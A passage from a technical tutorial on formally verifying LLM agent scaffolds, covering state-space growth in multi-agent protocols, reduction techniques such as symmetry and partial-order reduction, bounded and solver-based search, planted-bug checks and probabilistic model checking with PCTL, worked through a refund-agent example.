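| Agents | Editing shared code | Dining philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 525 | 336 |
| 5 | 33,000 | 17,000 |
| 7 | 2.1 million | 867,000 |

In the dining philosophers problem, each person at a round table needs both neighbouring forks to eat. Each extra agent brings its own lock and multiplies the number of states by about eight in the first column and about seven in the second. If the trend in the first column continued, nine agents would have about 134 million states.

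The effect of messages on the number of states is harder to predict. A queue stores the messages agents have sent, so here the number of message types does increase the number of states. With two types and room for three messages, one queue has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible contents, and 17 independent queues would have about 10²⁰ combinations. The largest task, in which seven agents write a survey paper, has 17 message channels but only 7.7 million states, presumably because its agents spend much of their time waiting for replies and most combinations never arise. Another seven-agent task has 20 channels and only 12,000 states.

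The paper concludes that verification time does not track the number of states, but its data support only the weaker claim that time does not always increase with the number of states. The three tasks that took longer than 30 seconds are all among the five with the most states. However, a task with 2.1 million states took 57 seconds, while the survey took 45.

The survey run averaged about 170,000 states a second. At that speed, TLC could get through the refund agent's 469 million histories with 8 calls in about 46 minutes, if it had enough memory. With 12 calls it would take almost two years. The version that keeps no transcript of outputs has 234 states with 12 calls.

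### Branches chosen too early

TLC accepted 30 of the 48 protocols on the first attempt. The other 18 needed 29 repairs in total: 20 for deadlocks, 5 for searches that ran out of time, 3 for syntax errors and 1 for an uncollected message.

Seven of the deadlocks came from the either/or construct. In the faulty protocols, an agent waiting for a message from either of two colleagues first chose which colleague to wait for and only then looked for a message. If it chose the first and only the second ever wrote, it waited forever. The repair combines the choice and the receipt into one step, so the agent can take a branch only if the message for that branch has arrived.

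The refund agent's finite model could contain the same mistake. A held refund ends in an approval or a rejection. If the finite model arbitrarily chose which one to wait for before the human had decided, the checker would report a deadlock that the real scaffold doesn't have. The language model's outputs are arbitrary choices made at the call, but the sender determines which message arrives.

Six more deadlocks came from agents that stopped too soon. In the survey task, a data analyst served each of four researchers once and then finished. When one researcher was told to revise, it sent a new request that nobody would read, which left the reviewer and the editor waiting too. TLC's counterexample had 97 steps. The repair replaced the analyst's fixed count with a separate completion flag for each researcher. This adds states, since a count from 0 to 4 has 5 values and four flags have 16 combinations,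 but the count didn't record enough for the analyst to stop correctly.

### When the search runs out of time

All five timeouts occurred on hard tasks with retry loops and arbitrary branching. A retry in the refund agent changes only a counter and perhaps a flag. In a group of agents, a retry can send another message while earlier ones are still queued, so the state must also include the messages left by each branch.

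The queues need a limit because an unbounded queue has infinitely many possible contents. *TraceFix* allows three messages per channel by default and reports an overflow as a violation, so the limit doesn't silently exclude runs. In a separate test on the five hard tasks with the most channels, four passed with limits of three, five and seven messages. The fifth, a manufacturing task, exceeded 300 seconds at all three limits, so the version that passed in under 60 seconds was probably smaller or simpler.

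The pipeline resolved the timeouts by simplifying the model, either lowering the queue limit or making the retries simpler than those in the running system. The paper acknowledges that this can remove behaviour the task was meant to include. The proof is then valid for the simplified protocol but covers less of the real one. If a repair dropped retries that agents still perform, the finite model no longer over-approximates the system, so a search that finds no violations doesn't rule out a deadlock during one of those retries.

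### What TraceFix verifies and what it enforces

TLC checks every step of each protocol in order. At runtime, a monitor only rejects messages on undeclared channels or with undeclared labels, and the locks admit only one agent at a time. The order of the steps is only an instruction in each agent's prompt, so the monitor won't stop an agent that ignores its prompt and takes two locks in the wrong order.

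An agent that departs from the order of steps breaks the condition that every step of the real system has a match in the finite model. With GPT-5-mini as the agents' model, 8.8% of monitored runs ended in a deadlock or a livelock, in which agents keep acting without making progress. The paper attributes these runs to such departures, but some may have another cause, because TLC didn't check for livelocks.

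| Runtime | Deadlock or livelock | All objectives met |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor checks channels, labels and locks | 8.8% | 81.5% |
| Mediator carries out all coordination | 4.5% | 44.7% |
| Protocol in the prompt only | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| Group chat without a protocol | 32.6% | 29.3% |

The verified protocols are still useful as instructions. In a comparison on 15 tasks under the same monitor, 14.1% of runs deadlocked or livelocked with protocols that had passed TLC, compared with 31.1% with protocols that had failed.

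A finite model of what the monitor enforces would let every agent attempt any permitted operation at any moment, so it would have far more transitions than the protocols that TLC checked. TLC would quickly find a state where two agents each hold a lock the other needs. The proposed remedy is for the monitor to track each agent's position in its protocol and reject steps out of order. The refund agent's scaffold already does the equivalent by applying the approval rule in code, regardless of the prompt.

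### Two models of shared documents

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes software that sits between several agents and the documents they share. Suppose one agent reads a database plan that specifies PostgreSQL, another agent changes the plan to SQLite, and the first then saves work based on the old version. The software logs which version of each document an agent has read. When the agent tries to save, the software compares the log with the current versions and rejects the save if another document the agent read has since changed.

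The finite model leaves out what the agents write and keeps the versions and the logs. With three agents and three documents, TLC found 20,763,484 distinct states and no violations, at a search depth of 28 levels. That state count is nearly five times the bound for three refund agents, even without any text in the model. The log is a kind of transcript, and it has to stay in the state because the code reads it at every save. It also has to go back a long way, since in one experiment agents had fetched only 26.1% of the documents they relied on in the same step that they relied on them.

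For four agents, Khan completed the search only for a reduced configuration of 2,811,301 states, with lower limits on versions and retries. The full search remains unfinished. A separate machine-checked proof covers any number of agents but assumes one axiom.

*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) models a protocol that lets agents avoid rereading a shared document that hasn't changed. Each agent's copy is in one of four conditions: modified, exclusive, shared or invalid. For three agents and one document, Parakhin reports about 2,400 states. The copies' conditions can combine in at most 4³ = 64 ways, so most of the total must come from counters for versions and steps. Parakhin says that the number of states grows combinatorially and that larger groups remain unchecked.

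| Model | Agents | Distinct states |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent, independent copies | 3 | At most 4,251,528 |
| *TraceFix*, shared code | 3 | 525 |
| *TraceFix*, survey paper | 7 | 7.7 million |
| Khan, full configuration | 3 | 20.8 million |
| Khan, reduced configuration | 4 | 2.8 million |
| Parakhin | 3 | About 2,400 |

The number of agents alone is a poor predictor of the state count here, since systems with three agents have anywhere from 525 to 20.8 million states. The limits on counters, queues and retries matter as much, and a state count is hard to interpret without them. For example, the specification printed in the paper that reports 2,400 states places no limit on the version number or the count of steps, so a checker exploring it would never run out of new states. Five reads in a row by one agent would also break the paper's own rule that no agent may be more than three steps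 out of date. The 2,400 figure must come from an unprinted version with limits, and readers can't tell how much those limits left out.

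## Reductions that keep the search feasible

One refund agent has 92 reachable states, so a checker can search them all without any reduction. Three copies have up to 4,251,528 joint states, and more if they share a record of refunded orders. The methods below make such a search smaller and are ordered from least effort to most. The first ones edit the finite model and work with any checker. The next exploit interchangeable agents, orders or steps. The last limit the length of a run or replace the search.

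Each reduction method is sound only under a certain condition. If the verifier violates that condition, the reduction may remove the only run that contains a bug, and the checker then wrongly reports that the property holds.

### Merging output classes

Two output classes can become one if, in every state, both are available or neither is, both lead to the same next state, and the property treats both steps alike. Nothing is lost, because every run that uses one class has a twin that uses the other. For the approval property, the refund agent's 12 classes become 6:

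| Merged class | Original classes | Effect on the state |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Both lookups, message, both refunds on another customer's order | Adds a call, resets the count of unusable outputs |
| Unusable | Refusal, truncated, malformed | Adds a call and an unusable output |
| Final answer | Final answer | Ends the run |
| Small refund | Own order, up to $100 | Pays |
| Approved refund | Own order, above $100, matches the approved call | Pays |
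| Unapproved refund | Own order, above $100, no match | Holds |

The bound on transitions falls from 162 × 12 = 1,944 to 162 × 6 = 972. In the part of the state space the agent can reach, the model's outputs cause 393 transitions instead of 825. The number of states stays the same.

The small refund and the approved refund should stay in separate classes, even though both pay. Checking the property requires knowing whether a payment above $100 had an approval, and a merged class would no longer show which payments are above $100.

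A program can find the merges by building a table with a row for each class and a column for each of the 162 states. Each cell holds the next state and any effect mentioned in the property, and the program merges classes with identical rows. The merges depend on the property. For example, checking "The model never receives another customer's order" requires separate classes for the two lookups, which leaves 7 classes and 1,134 transitions. The merges also depend on the scaffold's code, so the program has to run again whenever the code changes.

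The reduction grows with the number of tools. If an agent has forty tools that only read data, and the scaffold never branches on which one the model chose, all forty can share one class.

### Removing variables

Merging reduces the work per state, and removing facts that the property doesn't need reduces the number of states. The approval property doesn't refer to the number of model calls, and without that counter the refund agent has 162 / 9 = 18 states. Three copies of the agent then have 18³ = 5,832 states instead of 162³ = 4,251,528.

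If no remaining code reads the removed variable, the smaller model behaves exactly like the larger one. The scaffold does read the call counter, to end the run after eight calls. If the counter is removed, the finite model has to allow both outcomes wherever the code tests it, so the run may end or continue after every call. The finite model then has all the agent's runs and some extra ones, so a claim that holds for all the model's runs also holds for all the agent's runs.

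A common mistake is to freeze the variable instead. If the verifier holds the counter at zero, the counter never reaches its limit, and the search omits everything the scaffold does at that point, such as sending the fixed sentence and opening a ticket.

The refund agent can lose more than the counter:

| Facts kept | States at most | Reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Calls, unusable outputs, approval, refund sent | 162 | 92 |
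| Unusable outputs, approval, refund sent | 18 | 13 |
| Approval, refund sent | 6 | 5 |
| Approval | 3 | 3 |

The approval property holds even in the three-state model. Removing the approval as well brings back the spurious run in which a refund matches an approval that nobody gave.

Without the counter, the proof also no longer depends on the limit of 8 calls, so it still holds if the shop raises the limit to 50. However, the smaller model contains loops, so "every run ends" is false in it, and the verifier has to check that claim on the version with the counter.

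Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems*, remove variables from each agent's description before generating any states. Many earlier methods build the full state graph and then shrink it, which doesn't help if the full graph doesn't fit in memory. Kim and colleagues also say that lossless reductions typically shrink the graph by up to a factor of ten, which often still leaves it too large. They therefore let the reduced model have runs that the original lacks, and prove that claims true of all runs of the reduced model are also true of all runs of the original. This includes claims with deadlines if the two models' clocks always agree. Checking a refund agent that rejects a held refund after 24 hours would need the result for deadlines.

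### Removing all the data

*Agentproof*, the tool that found the email agent's dead end, keeps only the graph of steps and drops every variable, argument and branch condition. Xavier and colleagues extract the graph automatically from four agent frameworks. They estimate that writing the email agent by hand for SPIN, a general model checker, would instead take about 60 lines.

The tool translates each policy into a small automaton that reads the names of the steps. "Never call this tool" needs two states, and "after a draft comes a review" needs three. The search runs over pairs of a graph step and an automaton state, so a graph with V steps and an automaton with Q states give at most V × Q pairs. Across 15 policies and 18 test workflows of 5 to 12 steps each, the largest search had 24 pairs.

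The tool found structural faults in 5 of the workflows (27%) and reported that 10 (55%) lacked a human step that the policy required. Xavier and colleagues concede that some of the ten may not need a human step, and they count one as a false alarm. More usefully, the search found a draft email without a review step that 180 random runs had missed.

On artificial graphs, the structural checks took 0.04 milliseconds for 50 steps, 4 milliseconds for 1,000 and 105 milliseconds for 5,000. The policy search should scale similarly because the number of pairs grows in proportion to the graph, but the published timings don't include the search.

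Dropping the data has three costs, and the refund agent shows each of them.

The tool raises false alarms because it treats every branch of the graph as possible at any time. The refund agent pays $50 without human approval, so the graph has a path to `issue_refund` that skips the approval step, and the tool reports it. Splitting the payment into two steps, one for small refunds and one for large, removes the alarm. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often such false alarms occur.

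Even with the payment split, the check misses the faulty scaffold that pays $900 after a $150 approval. The policy language also misses some violations, because "A is followed by B" fails only if A happens again before B does. A run that holds one refund and ends without a decision would pass.

In LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, the tool can mislabel steps because it identifies a human step by looking for "human" in its name. A review step called `manager_signoff` counts as a language model call, which causes a false alarm. A step called `humanize_reply` would count as human review, which hides a real violation.

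The check takes almost no effort, so a developer whose agent is already written as a graph may as well run it before building any other model. A clean result shows that the steps connect properly, but checking the approval property still requires the predicates.

### Treating copies and orders as interchangeable

Symmetry reduction keeps one state from each group of joint states that differ only by swapping copies of the same agent. Suppose copy A of the refund agent is waiting for a human and copy B has just started. Swapping the two gives a different joint state, but the same things can happen from both, apart from the copies' names.

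Ip and Dill (1993), in *Better Verification Through Symmetry*, made symmetry reduction easy to use by adding a data type called a scalarset to the Murφ model checker. A scalarset is an unordered set of names. The model may store names, test them for equality and use them to index arrays, but it may not do arithmetic on them, compare their order or mention a particular one. Under these rules, renaming never changes the model's future behaviour. Before looking up a new state in its list, the checker therefore replaces it with a standard representative of all the states that differ only by renaming. Ip and Dill prove that the reduced graph contains a violation or a deadlock exactly when the full graph does, provided that the property also treats all names alike.

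The compiler can enforce the rules for symmetric types. *Exploiting Symmetry*, a tutorial page for the model checker SMV, makes a type of 32 index values symmetric by changing one keyword in its declaration.

For three copies of the refund agent, the reduction can save at most a factor of 3! = 6. Combined with the methods above, the upper bounds shrink as follows:

| Finite model of three copies | States | Transitions |
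|---|---|---|
| Unreduced | 4,251,528 | 153 million |
| Six classes instead of 12 | 4,251,528 | 77 million |
| Without the call counter | 5,832 | 104,976 |
| With interchangeable copies | 1,140 | 20,520 |
| Without the count of unusable outputs | 56 | 1,008 |

The totals leave out the shared record, which adds to them.

Symmetry reduction comes after the other two because finding a state's standard representative can take more computation than it saves. Ip and Dill checked a protocol that keeps the caches of several processors consistent. With three processors and two data values, there are 3! × 2! = 12 ways to rename the processors and values in a state.

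| Method, three processors | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 91,254 | 23 minutes |
| Try every renaming, keep the smallest result | 7,741 | 4.5 hours |
| Sort only the most significant part of the state | 9,002 | 13 minutes |

The method that needs less computation sometimes keeps two or three states from one group, which is harmless for safety properties because any member can represent the others. With four processors, the unreduced search ran out of its 80 megabytes of memory, while this method finished with 206,169 states. The hardware is three decades old, but the trade-off between sorting and searching still applies.

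A small asymmetry breaks the condition. If the scaffold serves the lowest-numbered chat first, or has a special rule for order 17, the chats or orders are no longer interchangeable. The restrictions on a scalarset would rule out such a model, but a verifier who merges states by hand gets no warning.

Treating orders as interchangeable shrinks the search more than doing the same for copies, because there are more orders. Suppose the shared record has a refund flag for each of a customer's ten orders, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If the orders are interchangeable, only the number of refunded orders matters, so 11 values (0 to 10) are enough. If a copy is holding a refund on one of the orders, the state must also record whether that order is among those refunded, which brings the total to 20 values.

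### Following one arbitrary order

For the claim "no order gets two refunds", even the count is unnecessary. At the start of the run, the finite model picks one order arbitrarily and records only whether that order has been refunded. For calls about other orders, the check for an earlier refund returns an arbitrary answer. The record has 2 values however many orders the customer has. A proof covers every order, because the checker would have found a violation for any order the model could have picked. Claims about totals, such as "no customer gets more than three refunds", still need the count.

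This works if the program treats all orders the same way. In their paper on model checking data-independent systems, Newcomb and Roscoe (2003) call a system data-independent in a type if it may receive, store and output values of that type and test them for equality, but do nothing else with them. The refund agent handles order numbers this way once the ownership predicate has separated out other customers' orders. It is not data-independent in amounts, because the scaffold compares them with $100.

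Wolper introduced the idea in 1986. According to *Verifying linear temporal properties of data insensitive controllers using finite instantiations* (Hojati, Dill and Brayton, 1997), he showed that a system that only moves data around satisfies certain properties for all integers exactly when it satisfies them for a few values. Wolper expected the user to recognize such systems and rewrite them by hand. With a scalarset the reduction is automatic, because Ip and Dill prove that if the model never uses the names to index an array, the number of reduced states stops growing once there are enough names.

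The number of values needed depends on the property. Two values suffice for "whenever b is true, x equals y". Hojati and colleagues apply this to a processor's memory. A signal that may fire at any moment marks one arbitrary load instruction, the model stores the value that load should return, and the checker compares it with the value actually returned.

Modeling a variable with too few values can hide a violation. Suppose a system stores three order numbers, and the claim is that at least two of them are always equal. If the model has only two possible order numbers, the claim is always true because three items can't all differ. With three possible numbers, the checker finds the state where all three differ.

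Liveness claims can need many more values. Hojati and colleagues construct a system that stores n numbers and compares a new pair at each step, with the claim that two compared numbers will eventually be equal. The claim holds with fewer than n possible values, because some pair has to match, but it fails with n, because all the numbers can differ. No fixed number of values is enough to check this claim for every n.

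Their small numbers also assume that the data never affects which branch the controller takes. The refund agent's scaffold does branch on one comparison, between a new call and the approved one, so a verifier should keep a predicate for that comparison rather than assume that two order numbers are enough.

### Skipping equivalent orderings

Suppose three agents each have four steps left, and no step affects any other agent. The steps can interleave in

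12! / (4!)³ = 34,650

ways, and all of them end in the same state. Many orderings share joint states, so a full search visits only 5³ = 125 states and 300 transitions. A search that follows just one ordering visits 13 states and 12 transitions. With seven such agents, the comparison is 78,125 states against 29. Choosing a few orderings to stand for the rest is called partial-order reduction. Godefroid and Wolper, in *A Partial Approach to Model Checking*, developed an early version to avoid the explosion that interleaving causes.

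Lee and Bae (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Networked PLC Controllers Interacting with Physical Environments*, set out when this is sound. Two steps are independent if, in every state where both are possible, neither prevents the other and both orders lead to the same state. A step is invisible if it changes nothing that the property reads. In each state the checker explores a subset of the possible steps, called an ample set, under four conditions:

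1. The subset is empty only if no step is possible.
2. No step that depends on one in the subset can happen before some step in the subset does.
3. If the checker leaves any step out, every step in the subset is invisible.
4. Every loop in the reduced graph contains at least one state where the checker explores every step.

The search needs to explore only one of the 34,650 orderings above if all twelve steps are invisible and steps by different agents are independent. For the refund agent, lookups in three separate chats meet both conditions.

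Even with this reduction, the checker must try every output class. If copy A is about to call its language model, a refusal and a refund request are two possible steps. Taking one rules out the other, so they are dependent and the checker has to try both. It can postpone only copy B's steps until it has done so.

Mistakes happen with payments that use the shared record. If copies A and B are both about to refund the same order, A's payment changes what B reads, so the steps depend on each other. If the verifier declares them independent, the checker may try only the ordering in which A reads, pays and writes before B reads. B then finds the refund and stops, so the checker misses the double payment. A safe rule is to call two steps independent only if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes.

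The fourth condition matters more after the verifier has removed the call counter, because copy A can then look up orders forever. A search that always lets A go first soon returns to a state it has already seen and stops there, without trying B's payment. The condition requires the checker to try B's steps somewhere in that loop.

Lee and Bae applied the method to industrial controllers that run separate programs and exchange messages. Only the order of the statements that send or receive messages can change the outcome. Their tool was about ten times faster than SpaceEx, a tool for systems with continuous physical behaviour. That comparison is between two whole tools, so it doesn't show how much of the speedup came from the reduction.

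### Bounding queues, retries and steps

Some models remain too large, or are infinite because a queue can grow or an agent can retry indefinitely. The verifier then sets a limit, as *TraceFix* had to do for its queues and its five timeouts.

A limit that the real software enforces is part of the system and removes nothing. The refund agent's 8 calls and 3 unusable outputs are limits of this kind. A limit that exists only in the finite model is different, because the real agent can go past it. Suppose the model allows three messages in a queue and a fourth arrives. The model has to do something:

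- If it drops the message, it explores a run in which the receiver never gets it, and misses the run in which the receiver does.
- If it makes the sender wait, it may report a deadlock that the real system doesn't have.
- If it stops exploring the run, every bug after that point disappears from the search without notice.
- If it reports a violation, the verifier learns that the limit is too small and sees the run that exceeded it.

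Only the last option keeps the proof sound. It turns the limit into a safety claim, such as "this queue never holds more than three messages", which the checker proves or refutes along with the others. If the claim holds, the limit has removed no behavior from the model. If it fails, the verifier can raise the limit or put the same limit into the real software, which would then reject a fourth message with an error. Retries are handled the same way, by adding a "limit reached" state to the model and having the checker show that no run reaches it.

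Lowering the refund agent's real limit from 8 calls to 3 reduces its maximum number of states from 162 to 72, but the search then misses any bug that needs a fourth call. After lowering a limit, as after leaving out a class, the verifier has to repeat the search in full before claiming a proof. Removing the counter is usually better, since it gives fewer states and covers runs of every length.

### Letting a solver do the search

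All the methods so far still visit states one by one. A solver can instead look for a bad run as the solution of one large formula. Let I describe the starting state, T(s, k, s′) a permitted step from s to s′ on output class k, and Bad(s) a violation. A violation within n steps exists exactly when some values satisfy

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, k₁, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₙ₋₁, kₙ, sₙ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₙ)).

The formula does not restrict the output classes k₁ to kₙ, so each call can return any class. Human decisions and other outside events need their own steps. A SAT solver, which decides whether a formula of yes-or-no variables has a solution, either returns values that give a counterexample or reports that no such values exist. This method is called bounded model checking. Eight calls with 12 classes have 12⁸ = 429,981,696 possible sequences, but the formula needs only four yes-or-no variables per call to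 encode the classes, or 32 in total, plus those that encode the states.

An SMT solver such as Z3 also handles integers, so the amounts can stay in the model as numbers and the verifier doesn't have to find predicates for them first.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* proposes this search for a skill's tool calls and says that Z3 can solve formulas of the required size in seconds. Its theorem covers only sessions up to the chosen length, so finding no violation with a limit of 100 calls doesn't rule out one in a session of 101.

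There are two ways to close this gap. The first is to make the real software enforce the same limit on run length. The refund agent makes at most 8 calls, and each can lead to at most one human decision, so a search of 16 steps covers every run. The second is to show that longer runs reach no new states. In the refund agent without its call counter, the state that takes longest to reach is five steps away: a held refund, an approval, a payment and two unusable outputs. A search of six steps therefore also covers every step out of every state. When the longest distance is unknown, the number of states, here 18, is a safe substitute, because a shortest path never visits a state twice.

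Solvers can also check the rules themselves. *MANTRA* (2026), which generates tests of whether tool-using agents comply with written rules, uses one document to derive a model of the permitted behaviour and a set of checks for a particular scenario. It then uses a solver to search for a run, up to a fixed length, that one accepts and the other rejects. A verifier can compare two independent versions of the approval rule in the same way, which would expose a disagreement about refunds of exactly $100.

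A solver is worth trying last because it requires translating the model into a formula that grows with every step. It suits agents with many possible outputs and short runs. For a model with a few thousand states, ordinary search is simpler, and its result isn't limited to runs up to a fixed length.

### Planting a known bug

A model checker may report "no violation found" because the scaffold is correct or because a faulty reduction removed the violation. To tell these cases apart, the verifier puts a bug into the scaffold's part of the finite model, applies the same reductions and runs the search again. If the checker doesn't report the bug, a reduction has removed it.

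| Planted bug | What a violating run needs | Faulty reduction it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold pays unapproved refunds instead of holding them | One call | The small, approved and unapproved refunds share a class |
| The scaffold skips the ownership test | One call | Refunds on other customers' orders still share the "no effect" class |
| The scaffold skips the approval test on the eighth call | Eight calls | The search stops after fewer calls, or the counter stays at zero |
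| Two copies check the shared record before either has paid | Two copies, one call each | The verifier declared the two copies' steps independent |

The second bug removes the ownership test to expose an outdated merge. Refunds on another customer's order belonged in the "no effect" class only because the scaffold rejected them. Without the test, a small refund on such an order is paid. If the verifier keeps the old list of merged classes, these refunds still have no effect in the model, and the checker wrongly reports that the agent never pays out on another customer's order.

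The checker should find the third bug immediately if the verifier has removed the counter correctly. Without the counter, the test "is this the eighth call?" can come out either way, so the checker can take the yes branch on the first call and report the payment. The run itself is spurious because the first call cannot be the eighth, but it shows that the model still contains the faulty branch.

Small models allow a more thorough comparison of the reduced and unreduced searches. The unreduced refund agent has 92 reachable states. Deleting the call counter from each leaves 13 distinct states, and the reduced search must reach all of them. For symmetry and partial-order reduction, the verifier can check a model with two copies both with and without the reduction, and compare the results before moving on to three or four copies.

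Xavier and colleagues report that *Agentproof* found every structural fault they had planted in their workflows. None of those faults involved an amount or an order number, so the test could not reveal what the tool misses by ignoring data. A planted bug only tests whether the search can reproduce the behaviour that triggers it. Each property therefore needs at least one bug of its own, and at least one bug should appear only in runs of the maximum length the search is claimed to cover.

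## Replacing arbitrary choice with measured probabilities

Suppose the shop changes the refund agent's limits so that it gives up on a customer after ten unusable outputs in a row instead of three. The checker still reports a run in which the customer gets no answer, because arbitrary choice allows any number of unusable outputs in a row. If 2% of outputs are unusable, independently of each other, the chance that ten particular calls all fail is 0.02¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷, so the counterexample isn't worth investigating. But if the customer's message contains something the language model always refuses, the first refusal makes the next nine almost certain. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to measure how often each class of output occurs and how that depends on what came before it.

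### Markov chains, decision processes and PCTL

A Markov chain is a finite model with a starting state and a probability P(s, s′) of moving from each state s to each state s′. For every s, these probabilities add up to 1. The next step depends only on the current state. A Markov decision process adds choices by giving each state one or more actions, each with its own probabilities for the next state. A rule that picks one action in every state turns the process into a Markov chain.

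The refund agent's finite model is already a simple Markov decision process. Its actions are the output classes and the human decisions, and each leads to one state with probability 1. The developer can therefore assign measured probabilities to some choices and leave the rest arbitrary.

Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, expresses bounds on such models. The formula

P<0.01 [ F gave_up ]

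means that the probability of ever reaching a state with the label "gave_up" is below 1%. F stands for "eventually", G for "always", and writing P=? in front asks for the probability itself. Dantas and colleagues suggest stating agents' safety rules this way, for example that an agent reads data without prior authentication with probability below 0.01. Only one of the 38 studies in their survey deals with probabilistic safety.

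To find the value, the checker solves one equation per state. Let x(s) be the probability of reaching a bad state from s. It is 1 if s is bad and 0 if no path from s leads to a bad state. Otherwise

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′), summed over all next states s′.

In a decision process, the checker computes this sum for each action and takes the largest, so the result is the worst case over all the choices the developer left arbitrary.

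### Five hundred calls to the refund agent

A developer might want to check the claim that fewer than 1% of runs end because of three unusable outputs in a row. The scaffold's classifier already labels every response, so the developer only has to count the unusable ones. If 10 of 500 logged calls were unusable, the estimated probability of an unusable output is 2%, and Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval of 1.09% to 3.64%.

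Let u be the probability that a call returns an unusable output, and leave the choice among the usable classes arbitrary. The worst case is a language model that never gives a final answer, because the run then lasts all eight calls and has the most chances to fail. Three unusable outputs in a row can start at any call from the first to the sixth. Starting at the first has probability u³. Starting at a later one also requires a usable output just before, which gives (1 − u)u³ each time. The total is

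u³ + 5(1 − u)u³ = u³(6 − 5u),

apart from a negligible correction for runs with two such streaks.

| Unusable outputs per call | Runs that give up | About one run in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09% (low end) | 0.0008% | 130,000 |
| 2.00% (estimate) | 0.0047% | 21,000 |
| 3.64% (high end) | 0.028% | 3,600 |

The formula cubes u, so an interval for u that spans a factor of about 3 produces an interval for the result that spans a factor of 36. Even its upper end is far below 1%.

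This model needs the call counter, although the approval proof does not. Without a limit on calls, three unusable outputs in a row eventually occur with probability 1 in the worst case. The model can't bound the share of runs that end without a final answer, because the language model may look up orders eight times. To bound that share, the developer would also have to measure how often final answers occur.

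The calculation treats all calls alike, although the log also records what came before each one. Suppose the counts look like this:

| Unusable outputs just before the call | Calls | Unusable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 491 | 6 | 1.2% |
| One | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Two | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The 500 calls and 10 unusable outputs are the same as before, but the unusable outputs now cluster, as they would if a customer's message kept triggering refusals. Replacing the single 2% with the three shares raises the probability of giving up to 1.2%, about 250 times the earlier figure, so the claim fails.

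The new figure is also uncertain, because the last row has only three calls. The 95% interval for that row's probability goes from 6% to 79%, and varying it over that range moves the result between about 0.2% and 2.8%. Splitting the calls by history removes a false assumption but leaves fewer observations for each estimate, so the developer needs a longer log to decide whether the claim holds.

### Asking the real model at every state

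The probabilities in a Markov chain can also come from the agent's environment. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, the environment is a Markov decision process, and the language model picks the action at every reachable state. Fixing the random seeds limits the model to one answer per state, so all the randomness in the chain that Storm checks comes from the environment.

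One test is a four-by-four grid of ice with holes in it. A move goes in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Four of five small open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a conventionally trained game-playing agent. The fifth, Mistral, had a probability of 0, but it could never have reached the goal, because its chain had only four states and the goal is at least six moves from the start.

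Another test checks whether a taxi runs out of fuel. With the smallest model, the taxi never ran out in a chain of six states, but two of the model's replies were faulty. The parser uses a default action when it can't read a reply, so the result may reflect that default as much as the model's choices.

The method queries the model once per state, so model calls dominate the running time. The largest chain completed had 691 states and took about 11 minutes. One reasoning model didn't finish its stock-trading task in five hours. For the refund agent, a fixed seed would hide the refusal rate the developer wants to know, because a model that refuses 2% of the time would appear in each state to refuse either always or never.

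### Following the likely tokens

A developer who can see a model's token probabilities can calculate the probability of a class without sampling. When the model wrote the refund amount under the strict schema, `150` had probability 0.80 after masking and `900` had 0.20. Following both branches to the end of the call gives the exact probability of each refund class for that prompt.

Free text has too many branches for this, so Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, follow only the likely ones. Their tool works as follows:

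1. From the current text, take the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α, but never more than k tokens.
2. Make one new state for each of these tokens, and send the remaining probability to an end state.
3. Repeat from each new state until the text has the chosen length.
4. Label the states with a score, such as a count of male or female words, and check a PCTL formula with Storm.

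For the prompt "The player won because", with five new tokens, α = 0.8 and k = 15, Gemma-7B produced 94 states and Mistral-7B about 255,000. Encoding and checking Mistral's output took about 13 hours and gave a probability of 3.65% for male-leaning wording and 0.30% for female-leaning wording, both of which are lower bounds. If every step drops 20% of the probability, only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% remains after five tokens, so the true figures could be much higher.

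Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, put a number on that gap. Their chain drops every token with a probability below 0.5% and every path whose total probability falls below 0.01%. It stops after 20 tokens. Each dropped path goes to one of three end states: low probability, invalid form or cut off. Let M be the real model, D the chain, and φ a property that only finished texts can have. Then

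P_D(φ) ≤ P_M(φ) ≤ P_D(φ) + P_D(low probability) + P_D(invalid) + P_D(cut off).

The lower bound holds because every path in the chain is a real path with its original probability. The upper bound assumes that every dropped path would have ended in φ. If no continuation can make an invalid beginning valid, the "invalid" term drops out.

A safety claim depends on the upper bound for the probability of a violation. Spieker and colleagues tested a small model that plans manufacturing steps, where shaping has to come before finishing. In the version with the most training data, no explored plan broke this order, but the chain had dropped 2.6% of the probability on average. The model may therefore still break the order up to 2.6% of the time, so this result can't prove a bound of 1%. The researchers warn that a computed probability of zero doesn't prove that a violation can't happen.

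The method also finds problems that test accuracy doesn't show. A version trained on a tenth of the data got 99.7% of test plans right, but the chain guaranteed a correctly ordered plan with probability 0.9 or more for only 25% of parts.

The obstacle is the number of states. A chemistry model with a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens needed 13,150 states per prompt on average, and nearly nine minutes to build and check them. Commercial models have vocabularies some 75 times larger, and their providers may not reveal all the token probabilities. A tight schema avoids this problem. The self-hosted setup with three orders and five amounts permits only 15 texts, so the developer can follow them all and get an exact answer. That answer covers only one prompt, however, and every customer conversation is a different prompt.

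### Learning a chain from recorded runs

Counting transitions in recorded runs avoids that problem because the counts average over many prompts. It also needs no access to the model's internals, whereas *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) builds Markov chains from a language model's hidden states.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, reduce each step of a run to the answers to a few predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". They count how often each combination of answers follows each other one. To avoid giving probability zero to steps that the log happens to lack, they add one to each count:

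P(s′ | s) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k),

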